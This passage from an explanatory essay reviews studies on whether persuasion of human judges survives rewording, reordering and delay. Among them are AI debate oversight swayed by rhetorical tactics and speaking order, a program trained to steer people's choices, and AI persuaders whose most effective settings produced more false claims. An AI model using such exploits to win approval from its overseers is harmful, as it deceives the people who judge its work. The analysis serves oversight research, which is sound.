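One pair of experiments did show people the same content in two forms, and in one of them the bias shrank considerably. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) adapted the table task for people in Britain. The political version was about whether support for Islamic extremism rose or fell in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. In one table, support had risen in 181 of the 242 towns that relaxed their rules and in 87 of the 104 that did not. The first number is larger, but the proportions are 75 and 84 percent, so a rise was less common in the towns that relaxed their rules.

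The researchers compared people who scored at least one standard deviation above or below the mean on a measure of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers attitudes to authority, convention and tradition. In the second experiment, high scorers answered correctly 64.1 percent of the time when the table showed a rise in extremism and 31.1 percent when it showed a fall. When they then saw the same table with percentages added, their accuracy stayed at 64.1 percent for a rise and increased to 62.2 percent for a fall, almost closing the gap. Among low scorers, who did better when extremism fell, the gap narrowed from 18.9 to 13.3 points.

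An invariance check that restated the counts as percentages would therefore have changed the verdicts of many biased readers. Kunda's account predicts this, because the percentages left less room to justify the preferred answer. But the form of the restatement mattered. In the first experiment, the second showing came with a written explanation of the calculation, and the bias shrank by no more than chance could explain. Rewording the sentences around the table while leaving the raw counts alone would probably have changed even fewer verdicts.

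No control group saw the table twice without help, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The political comparison in the second experiment involved only 171 people, split into four groups. The percentages may also have been new information for readers who could not work them out, in which case the two versions were not equivalent for them.

The tables contained no endorsements, but clear information seems to help when party cues are present too. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) summarizes a study by Ryan McKay and a colleague in which people who received clear information about a policy were less likely to let their party decide their opinion. Encouraging people to think harder had no measurable effect. By contrast, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014), in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, found that partisan reasoning about an energy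 law depended on whether they explicitly prompted people to form an accurate opinion. A change in the judge's goals may therefore sometimes weaken an identity appeal, but neither study tested ordinary changes of state such as fatigue or delay.

A much larger experiment suggests that party cues do not stop people from being persuaded by arguments against their party leader's position. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, 2023) tested 48 messages on 24 policy issues with 4,531 American partisans. Some participants learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message. The leaders' positions influenced opinions, often more than the messages did, but the messages changed opinions about as much whether or not participants learned that their leader disagreed.

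The leader's position and the arguments therefore seem to have had separate, additive effects. In the earlier score model, an identity appeal would be a shared bias of limited size, which strong evidence could outweigh. Cohen's results look more extreme, perhaps because his students were judging invented policies they knew nothing else about. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand got results that held across many issues, but they too compared responses with and without a cue, not responses to different wordings of the same cue.

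### Honest updating from different beliefs

Some of these results might not involve motivated reasoning. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, point out that people with different political identities usually also have different beliefs about the facts. A Democrat and a Republican may read a study of gun bans differently because they started with different expectations, even if neither cares which side is right.

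A calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose a sound study gives the correct result 90 percent of the time, a flawed one does so 50 percent of the time, and half of all studies are sound. A reader who is 80 percent sure that a ban reduces crime expects a sound study to agree with her with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

If the study agrees with someone who is 80 percent sure of a claim, the probability she should give to its being sound is 0.74/(0.74 + 0.5), or 60 percent. If it disagrees with her, the probability is 0.26/(0.26 + 0.5), or 34 percent. For someone who is 80 percent sure of the opposite, the two figures are swapped. Both people follow the rules of probability, but each finds the same study more convincing when it supports her own side.

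The table task is a harder case for this explanation because participants must say what the numbers show, not whether the ban works. Gustafsson and colleagues argue that letting prior beliefs affect the answer is irrational whatever the cause. Still, someone who can't work out the proportions has to guess, and the natural guess is what she already believed. In their first experiment, high scorers on the authoritarianism scale also read the skin-cream table correctly 67.9 percent of the time when the cream worked and 36.0 percent when it made rashes worse. Skin cream has no connection to political identity, so expectations alone may produce this kind of bias, although the second experiment did not replicate this result.

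Political identity still seems to matter after researchers allow for prior beliefs. Tappin and colleagues found a direct effect of identity when they controlled for those beliefs. They did not find that this effect was larger among more sophisticated reasoners, who instead relied more on their prior beliefs. Stagnaro and colleagues also still found the bias after controlling for prior beliefs. Part of the apparent effect of identity could come from beliefs that the researchers' questions missed. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook are more sceptical, having found very little evidence of motivated reasoning, and little partisan disagreement, across a wide range of contentious scientific issues.

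Cohen's experiments avoid part of the objection because he assigned the endorsements at random, so students' prior beliefs about welfare were the same on average in every group. But an endorsement is also evidence, because a liberal who knows little about a policy can sensibly infer from its Democratic support that it probably fits her values. As with the chief engineer's signature, that inference is sound only if the support depends on the policy's content. Cohen attached Democratic support to opposite policies, and it made liberal students more favorable to either policy.

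For the utility, the objection changes the explanation of the reviewer's error more than the risk of it. A report that appeals to a mistaken belief, such as that no pumping station lasts beyond forty years, may win her approval in every wording, whether she learned the belief from a bad textbook or holds it because everyone at her institute does. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. A reviewer who is merely mistaken should change her mind when she sees good records of older stations, while one who is protecting her standing among colleagues may look for reasons to dismiss them.

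### Judges with other loyalties

An appeal to one group's identity should fail with judges outside the group and may backfire with the group's rivals. Cohen's first study is the clearest example. The last column of the table below shows the average rating that a panel with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives would give.

| Policy and supporters | Liberals | Conservatives | Half-and-half panel |
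|---|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 | 3.80 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 | 4.94 |
| Stringent, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 | 4.35 |
| Stringent, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 | 3.71 |

Averaged over the two policies, changing the endorsing party moved liberals by 2.3 points and conservatives by 2.8 points in the opposite direction. It moved the mixed panel by only about a quarter of a point. The biases in the meta-analysis were nearly equal on the two sides, which is a further reason to expect them to offset each other.

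But they don't fully cancel for each policy. The mixed panel rated the generous policy 1.14 points higher when Republicans supported it, and the stringent policy about 0.6 points higher when Democrats did. With only about nine students in each group, the second difference is uncertain. Cohen suggests that people may trust a party more when it seems to act against its usual bias. That trust is often reasonable, but an optimizer working on a mixed panel could learn to look for unexpected supporters.

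The effect of an endorsement also depends on how the panel reaches its decision. Suppose each judge would approve an unsound report 30 percent of the time on its merits, and an endorsement raises this to 70 percent among members of the favoured group and lowers it to 10 percent among their rivals. If the utility needs approval from one judge on each side, the endorsement reduces the chance of joint approval from 9 to 7 percent. But if it uses a majority vote among three judges, two of whom belong to the favoured group, the endorsement raises the chance of approval from 22 to 53 percent. Requiring both sides to agree could also block a sound report, if its endorsement puts off one side.

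A split along group lines suggests that loyalty may be involved, but it doesn't prove that the report exploited anyone. Even without endorsements, liberals in Cohen's study preferred the generous policy and a small group of 13 conservatives preferred the stringent one. The two camps may simply value different things. Disagreement is more informative on a factual question, such as whether a repaired station will last twenty years, where the two sides can't both be right.

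The judges on a mixed panel also need to differ in the identity a report appeals to. Judges from rival parties may all be engineers, or may all have lived through the same flood, and a report can appeal to what they share. Changing the panel's politics would not expose such an appeal, or a bias that nearly everyone has. The panel would also offer less protection if each judge received a version tailored to her own loyalties. However, AI persuaders have so far gained little from personalization, and recasting an argument in the other side's moral terms has had poor results.

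### How far the evidence reaches

There is good evidence that identity can influence verdicts, especially on politically charged questions where the material is hard to interpret or the judge knows little else about it. The evidence that this influence survives all three changes is much weaker. Cohen's follow-up suggests that an endorsement can work without the original rhetoric, but in the closest thing to a within-person test, adding percentages to a table removed much of the bias. None of these studies varied order to test the appeal, or retested the same judges after a delay to see whether their verdicts held.

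Identity appeals are therefore a plausible source of exploits that survive rewording, but mainly when the judges share a loyalty that bears on the question. The case for this is weak when the panel is mixed, or when a reviewer is deciding about pumps that no party cares about.

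## Which mental shortcuts survive rewording, reordering and delay?

An appeal to identity works only on judges who share that identity. To win over a mixed panel, an optimizer would do better to exploit a mental shortcut that nearly everyone uses, such as trusting a claim because it sounds familiar. Such shortcuts save effort and usually lead to good answers, and people seldom notice using them. One famous error shows why we need to test whether even the most ingrained shortcuts get past every invariance check.

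### An error that shrank when the question changed

In Tversky and Kahneman's "Linda" problem, people read about an outspoken 31-year-old woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They then say which is more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent of the students in one test chose the second answer. It cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller:

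P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist | teller) ≤ P(teller).

In the Linda problem, many people judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They seem to judge probability by resemblance, and her description sounds like a feminist's. Psychologists long treated this mistake as a deep feature of human judgment, partly because it persisted in many versions of the problem.

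The psychologist Klaus Fiedler then asked instead how many out of 100 people who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. The share of people making the error fell from about nine in ten to about two in ten. Picturing 100 people apparently makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other. Later experiments by Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman found that asking about frequencies does not always remove the error and small details of the wording still matter.

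Swapping synonyms in the Linda problem would probably leave people's answers unchanged, which would suggest that the error survives rewording, but replacing probabilities with counts would suggest the opposite. Whether a shortcut survives therefore depends on which rewordings are tested. Some of Fiedler's participants may also have been answering a different question, since "probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday speech. If so, the probability and count versions did not carry the same information, and a changed answer does not count as a failure of invariance.

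### Believable conclusions

People tend to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) tested this with arguments made of two premises and a conclusion. Participants had to say whether the conclusion followed from the premises, regardless of whether they believed it.

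One argument ran: no cigarettes are inexpensive, some addictive things are inexpensive, therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. This is valid, because the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises but not in the conclusion makes the argument invalid. In the first experiment of *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018), participants accepted 92 percent of both valid and invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 46 percent of the valid arguments and 8 percent of the invalid ones.

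Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies, with 993 participants, in which people also rated their confidence. Overall, a believable conclusion made people more willing to accept both valid and invalid arguments, but no worse at telling them apart, although the pattern varied with people's reasoning ability. So people don't necessarily stop reasoning once they like the conclusion, even though the earlier figures make it look that way.

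Suppose a judge's impressions of how strong arguments are follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 1 for valid arguments and 0 for invalid ones. If she accepts any argument above 0.5, she accepts 69 percent of the valid arguments and 31 percent of the invalid ones. If a believable conclusion lowers her threshold to −0.5, she accepts 93 percent of the valid arguments and 69 percent of the invalid ones. The gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to 24, even though she judges the strength of arguments as well as before.

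Lowering the threshold has the same effect as adding a fixed amount to every score, like the shared bias in the earlier score model. A faithful rewording of the pumping-station report keeps its conclusion, which stays just as believable. Belief bias should therefore survive rewording, but this is an inference, because the studies compared different arguments rather than asking one person to judge the same argument in several wordings.

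Reordering might weaken belief bias. *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* describes a think-aloud study by Evans and colleagues in which belief had more influence on people who mentioned the conclusion first, while those who began with the premises reasoned better. A reviewer who reads the recommendation last might therefore examine the case for it more carefully than one who reads it first. But people who start with the premises may simply be better reasoners. The order of information within the premises can also influence answers by itself, an effect that Morley, Evans and Handley studied alongside belief bias in *Belief bias and figural bias in syllogistic reasoning*. A verdict that changes after reordering therefore does not prove that the original verdict was based on belief.

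There is less evidence on changes of state, such as mood. In *Effects of Depressed Mood on Syllogistic Reasoning*, 115 people filled in a questionnaire about depressed mood and judged a set of arguments the next day. They correctly judged 70 percent of the arguments set in a normal garden and 63 percent of those set in an unbelievable "genetic" one. This design compares people whose moods differ, whereas an invariance check would need to compare the same person's judgments in two moods.

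Belief bias helps an optimizer only where the judge's beliefs are wrong, as with the reviewer who thinks no pumping station lasts beyond forty years. If she rightly believes the station is failing, even a weak argument for replacing it leads her to the correct verdict. An AI judge may not do better, since *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that AI systems share this kind of bias.

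### Repeated claims

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to find a statement truer if they have encountered it before. In a typical experiment, people read a list of obscure statements and later rate the truth of a mix of old and new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations.

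This shortcut has survived rewording in the experiments so far. Ratings rose by 0.63 of a standard deviation when statements were repeated in different words with the same meaning, compared with 0.36 for exact repeats, but the difference was not significant. Only 16 of the 366 estimates involved reworded statements, so the higher figure is uncertain. Time limits and warnings during the rating stage made no detectable difference, which suggests that some changes in a person's state would not expose the effect.

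Delay weakens the illusory truth effect, the tendency to judge repeated statements as truer than new ones. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) showed people 64 trivia statements and had them sort each one by topic. Participants then rated the truth of 16 of these statements and 16 new ones at each of four sessions, held immediately, a day, a week and a month later. Each session used a different set of statements. The analysis included 567 people, 507 of whom provided usable ratings in the last session.

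| Time since first reading | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

About four-fifths of the effect had disappeared after a month. Ye and colleagues found no such steady decline, but they mostly compared separate studies that used different tasks and materials. Henderson and colleagues tested delay better by following the same people with the same procedure. However, their participants rated each statement only once, so the results don't show whether a judge would change an earlier verdict.

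The effect also creates a problem for invariance checks, because a reviewer who rereads a report sees its claims twice. Suppose an alarming phrase raises her rating of a claim's truth by 0.3 points, and a colleague removes the phrase before she rereads the report a week later. If repetition adds 0.27 points, her rating falls by only 0.03, and the check fails to detect the phrase's influence. The distortion would probably be smaller in practice, because the reviewer also rates the claim on first reading. Ye and colleagues found that the effect shrank to 0.10 of a standard deviation when people judged the truth of statements on first reading. Showing each version to a different judge would avoid the problem.

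A report can also repeat a claim within its pages. A colleague who rewrites it sentence by sentence will keep all the repetitions unless his instructions let him cut them.

The leading explanation for the illusory truth effect is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. If so, clear prose should also make a claim more convincing. A clumsier rewrite might then reveal that a judge was responding to ease of reading. But if the same colleague writes every version in an equally clear style, the check won't test for this effect.

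### Rhetorical tactics in AI debates

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested length, technical language and two other tactics on human judges. They studied debate, a proposed method of overseeing AI in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Debate is meant to make false claims harder to defend, because an opponent can attack them.

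The researchers used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and neither could invent evidence. The two sides first presented facts from the story, then argued their cases, then replied to each other.

Each story had one ordinary debate. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to use one of four tactics, and left the other side's text alone:

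- In the anchoring version, the side kept returning to facts it had stated at the start.
- The fallacy version relied on a common reasoning error, such as treating two options as the only ones.
- The jargon version used legal, forensic or professional-sounding terms.
- The verbose version was longer than it needed to be.

The researchers applied each tactic to the side accusing the culprit and, separately, to the side accusing the innocent suspect, and wrote two variants for each side. That gave 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2), or 68 debates. After exclusions, there were 369 participants, who each judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the culprit.

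When the first speaker used a tactic, 66.9 percent of participants chose that speaker's suspect. When the second speaker used one, 49.7 percent chose the first speaker's suspect. Moving the tactic from one side to the other shifted verdicts by about 17 points. The average gain for the side using the tactic is half of that, an estimated 8.6 points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2).

In the ordinary debates, 70.8 percent of the 72 participants chose the first speaker's suspect, a larger share than when the first speaker used a tactic. In the raw figures, only the second speaker gained from using a tactic, but the statistical model assumed that both speakers gain equally. Chance may explain this mismatch, because the ordinary debates had so few participants.

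The estimates for the separate tactics were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant, since only 72 to 76 people saw each one, and there was no evidence that the tactics differed in strength. Length came closest to significance, with an interval from −0.8 to 22.3. So the study supports the claim that such tactics sway people, but it doesn't establish that length or jargon does so on its own. The longer versions also contained an extra supporting reason, which a careful judge might properly consider.

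Among participants who saw a manipulated debate, only 30 percent identified the side using the tactic, and only 11 percent identified the tactic itself. Those who identified the side were less likely to choose it (48 percent, compared with 63 percent of the others), but they were no better at finding the culprit. Nearly half of the people who saw an ordinary debate also reported bias, so asking a judge whether a text seemed biased would produce many false alarms.

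Liu and colleagues had six AI models judge each manipulated debate and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the tactic and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. This screening is a mild form of optimization against AI judges, and the resulting debates did sway people. They may have swayed people more than unscreened debates would have, but the study did not compare the two, so it is unclear how much the screening contributed.

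The study was not an invariance check, because nobody judged the same debate in two wordings. Each manipulated debate also had only about five readers, too few to compare variants. Whether the tactics survive rewording depends partly on what the rewriter preserves. A sentence-by-sentence rewrite keeps a long text long, as in the case of the reviewer who ranked reports by length. A false choice between two options also survives any faithful paraphrase. Jargon should survive less often, because a rewrite in plain language removes it.

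### Who speaks first

The largest difference in the study came from speaking order, not from any of the four tactics. Participants found the culprit 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. In the ordinary debates, the figures were 75 and 32 percent. Participants also chose the side using a tactic 67 percent of the time when it spoke first and 50 percent when it spoke second.

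If speaking order caused these gaps, a reordering check would show it. The utility could present the case for replacement first to half of its judges and the case for repair first to the other half. If approval of replacement fell from, say, 65 to 45 percent when its case came second, the utility would know that order was influencing the verdicts.

The study can't establish that speaking order was the cause. Within each story, the same side spoke first in every debate. The culprit's accuser went first in two stories and second in the other two, so comparing the two orders also means comparing different stories. Among participants who explained their reasoning, accuracy ranged from 72 percent in one story to 29 percent in another, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in the two stories with the highest accuracy. Those stories may have been easier to solve. To separate the two explanations,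 researchers would have to run each debate again with the speaking order reversed.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

An AI system can also give a wrong answer and explain it in the style of an expert. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied this with 205 people, who each saw 40 questions with an AI system's answers and explanations. Ten of the answers were right and thirty were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on.

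The researchers had an AI model write the explanations in assigned styles. They varied the type of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the visual presentation, which gave 126 possible styles (7 × 3 × 3 × 2). Smaller AI models checked that each explanation followed its assigned style, and the researchers removed the explanations that seemed least trustworthy to an AI judge.

Participants said they had relied on the explanation for about 65 percent of answers, whether right or wrong. In these cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When participants relied on their own knowledge, they trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (4.47 compared with 5.76).

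People trusted right answers more than wrong ones on easy questions (4.98 compared with 3.69), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more (4.72 compared with 4.52). A reviewer judging a thirty-year forecast is more like the people who faced hard questions, because she can't check the answer against what she already knows.

These results show that people who relied on the explanations barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They don't show how much trust the persuasive style added, because no group saw wrong answers without an explanation. Fan and colleagues also measured stated trust, which may differ from what people would do if a decision depended on it.

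In the comparison of styles, a neutral tone generally earned more trust than flattery or expressions of empathy. Rewriting a flattering report in dry, professional prose to remove its persuasive force might therefore make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Citations and statistics were the most consistently effective form of evidence, and a faithful rewrite would keep them. The number of factual claims may also matter.

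The evidence on confident tone is weaker. Some explanations in the experiment admitted uncertainty, such as by stating only 65 percent confidence in the recommendation. In factual subjects such as medicine and engineering, the type of reasoning, including such admissions, made little difference to trust, so removing confident language might do little to expose a wrong answer in those subjects. However, no participant rated both a confident and a hesitant version of the same explanation.

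### Which change defeats which shortcut

The table below groups the shortcuts by the change most likely to stop them from working. "Measured" means an experiment compared the relevant conditions, though not necessarily by asking the same person twice. "Expected" marks an inference, and "not tested" means none of the experiments described here examined the question.

| Shortcut | Rewording | Reordering | Delay or another state |
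|---|---|---|---|
| **Rewording** | | | |
| Judging by resemblance (Linda) | Measured: the error often shrinks when the question uses frequencies | Not tested | Not tested |
| Trusting technical language | Expected to weaken in plain language | Not tested | Not tested |
| Trusting what is easy to read | Expected to weaken if a version is harder to read | Not tested | Not tested |
| **Reordering** | | | |
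| Favouring the first speaker | Not tested | Expected to show up when speakers swap, if order caused the gap in Liu and colleagues | Not tested |
| **Delay** | | | |
| Believing repeated claims | Measured: survives, from 16 estimates in Ye and colleagues | Not tested | Measured: falls by four-fifths in a month in Henderson and colleagues; time limits made no detectable difference |
| **No clear candidate** | | | |
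| Accepting believable conclusions | Expected to survive | May weaken if the reader starts with the premises | Not tested within one person |
| Favouring longer texts | Expected to survive if the length stays the same | Not tested | Not tested |
| Trusting a confident or expert style | Measured across different explanations: a neutral tone earned more trust than flattery | Not tested | Not tested |

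Many cells in the table are empty, and no shortcut has been measured under all three changes. Belief bias is the most likely to remain exploitable however an argument is framed, but mainly because a faithful rewording has to keep the same conclusion. Repetition has the best evidence of surviving rewording, but most of its effect disappears if the judge waits a month before giving her first verdict.

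The utility can expose some shortcuts more easily by letting its colleague change more of the report. He could cut every version to the same length, remove repeated claims and replace technical terms with plain ones. A report approved because of its length or jargon would then be more likely to fail the check. But he cannot replace a believable conclusion with an unbelievable one, because the reviewer would then be judging a different recommendation.

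## Have AI systems found persuasion that holds up under such checks?

An optimizer could use trial and error to find weaknesses like belief bias and the illusory truth effect, which psychologists identified by studying how people think. Several research teams have tested how well AI systems can persuade people in a simple game, in political conversations, and in tasks where people judge whether an answer is correct. None of the teams reworded or reordered the material and tested it again, although two studies asked people for their opinions again after a month or more. The experiments show how persuasive AI systems are and what methods they use, but we mostly have to infer whether their persuasion would pass an invariance check.

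### Steering choices in a simple game

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) provides an early example. In one of its three tasks, a person chose between a left and a right square in each of 100 rounds, and a smiley or sad face showed whether the choice had earned a reward. Before each round, a program decided whether each square would give a reward. Its goal was to make the person choose one particular square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square in total, so it could not assign more rewards to the target.

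Training the program on real people would have taken too long, so the researchers trained it against a neural network that predicted people's choices. The network had learned from records of 484 people who had played without any steering. When 157 new people played against the program, they chose the target 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent one might expect from equal rewards. The network had chosen it 76.4 percent of the time, so about three-quarters of the program's advantage carried over to people.

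The program placed the target's rewards in rounds when the person was likely to choose the target, and the other square's rewards in rounds when she was unlikely to choose that square, so she seldom saw them. If someone shuffled the same 50 rewards at random across the rounds, each square would give a reward a quarter of the time, whatever the person chose. A reordering check should therefore defeat this exploit, which makes it fragile in the terms used for reports. The experiment is still relevant to the pumping station because it shows that a search against simulated judges can find a weakness in real ones.

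### Which methods persuaded people in conversation

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, 2025), tested how well AI models persuade people in political conversations. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 positions, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

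The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The basic one was to be as persuasive as possible. Asking for facts and evidence added 2.29 points over the basic instruction, the largest gain of any strategy. Two well-known psychological techniques did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which means presenting an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which means asking about the listener's experiences and listening without judging. Giving the model information about the person, such as their initial opinion, age and politics, added only 0.43 points on average.

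So although a party's name strongly swayed Cohen's students, these AI systems gained more persuasiveness from using facts than from tailoring their case to the listener. The comparison covers only how well models from early 2025 used each technique, and a skilled human canvasser might do better than they did with deep canvassing.

Hackenburg and colleagues also searched directly for persuasive replies. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI system wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. With two openly available models, this selection added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3, or nearly a third. With commercial models, it added only 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8, possibly because their candidate replies were too alike for selection to make much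 difference. Training the open models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect.

Persuasiveness also varied with training whose purpose is not public. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believed the two were the same size. They estimated that training a model with ten times the computing power would add only 1.59 points. A developer could therefore make a model noticeably more persuasive while training it for something else.

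### More claims, and more false ones

The methods that persuaded people most also tended to produce more factual claims. When told to use facts, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation averaged 0.77, but its uncertainty interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

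The number of claims doesn't seem to explain all of the gain from selecting replies. Selection added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. That rate comes from comparing instructions and may not apply to selected replies, but the gap suggests that they had some other advantage. The study doesn't identify it, so we can't tell whether a paraphrase would remove it.

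A fact-checking system rated 81 percent of all claims as more accurate than not, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Claims were less accurate where persuasion was strongest. When told to use facts, the March version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 percent of its claims, compared with 78 percent otherwise. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was accurate in 56 percent of its claims when told to use facts and 70 percent otherwise in one experiment, and in 72 and 82 percent in another. The table shows how other changes affected persuasion and accuracy.

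| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies by predicted effect, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Imitating the most persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| Telling a model to make up information, compared with telling it to use facts | −0.73 (could be chance) | −2.51 |

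The last row suggests that the falsehoods were a side effect of making many claims, not the reason people were persuaded. The researchers also found no sign that false claims persuaded people better than true ones after accounting for the total number of claims. Still, a developer who selects only for persuasion may get more falsehoods without wanting them. The combination of model, instruction and training that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive had an average effect of 15.9 points, and 30.0 percent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0 percent for the average combination.

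### AI systems against expert persuaders

If the advantage comes from producing many claims quickly, an AI system should be able to out-persuade people who argue for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses for changing minds. They moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a neutral conversation, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

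The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters improved by 1.0 point, which could have been chance, and the AI systems were still 4.1 points ahead. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' had averaged 54 words and taken 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, AI systems and coached debaters were equally persuasive, at nearly 10 points each.

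The limit also cut the AI systems' factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Because length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Other evidence suggests that the number of claims mattered. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

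Another experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. People talked with an AI system or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. This shows that AI systems can influence what people do as well as what they say in a survey, though a decision about £1 is far less serious than one about a pumping station.

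### Would a reworded case persuade as well?

A case built on many factual claims should be hard to weaken by rewording, because a faithful rewrite keeps every claim. The experiments offer some indirect support for this. The effects appeared across hundreds of positions and several AI models, so they can't depend on one lucky phrase. In the 2026 study, the AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for emphatic and hedging language did not reduce the AI systems' advantage. Removing the emphasis from their arguments would therefore probably do little to make them less persuasive.

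However, nobody compared two wordings of the same claims. Conversations are also harder to reword than reports, because each reply depends on what the person has just written. In the 2025 study, some people instead read a 200-word message by GPT-4o, which is closer to reading a report. The message moved them by 6.1 points, about two-thirds of the effect of talking to the model. A written report might therefore be less persuasive than a conversation.

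Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, much as a judge might favour a longer report. The last would be a mental shortcut, while the other two could be sensible responses to evidence. In all three cases, the effect would survive a rewording that keeps every claim, so the utility could not tell from a passed check which one was at work.

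There are good reasons to call much of this persuasion legitimate. Most of the claims were accurate, and someone who knows little about a policy should change her mind when she learns relevant facts about it. Many of the questions also had no single correct answer. But the researchers assigned the positions, and the models had to find facts to support them. True claims selected to support a fixed conclusion can mislead in the same way as the report about three failed stations. These experiments can't show how often that happened, because they measured whether each claim was accurate, not whether the selection was fair.

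Fact-checking can catch the false claims, but it might not remove much of the persuasion. The most persuasive combination made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which about 7 were inaccurate. If each claim contributes 0.30 points, deleting those 7 would remove about 2 of the 15.9 points of persuasion. This is a rough estimate, since the 0.30 figure comes from a correlation and a correction might weaken the case more than a deletion would. It also assumes that a false claim persuades as well as a true one, which fits the data from both studies.

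The people being persuaded could not do this checking themselves. In the 2026 study, the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned a lot from false claims, just as they did from accurate ones.

A mixed panel also wouldn't offer the protection against an optimizer that relies on information that it offers against appeals to identity, because information can persuade judges who don't share a loyalty. The AI systems out-persuaded human persuaders by a significant margin in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups examined. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48 percent of those who talked with an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders.

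### What is left after a delay

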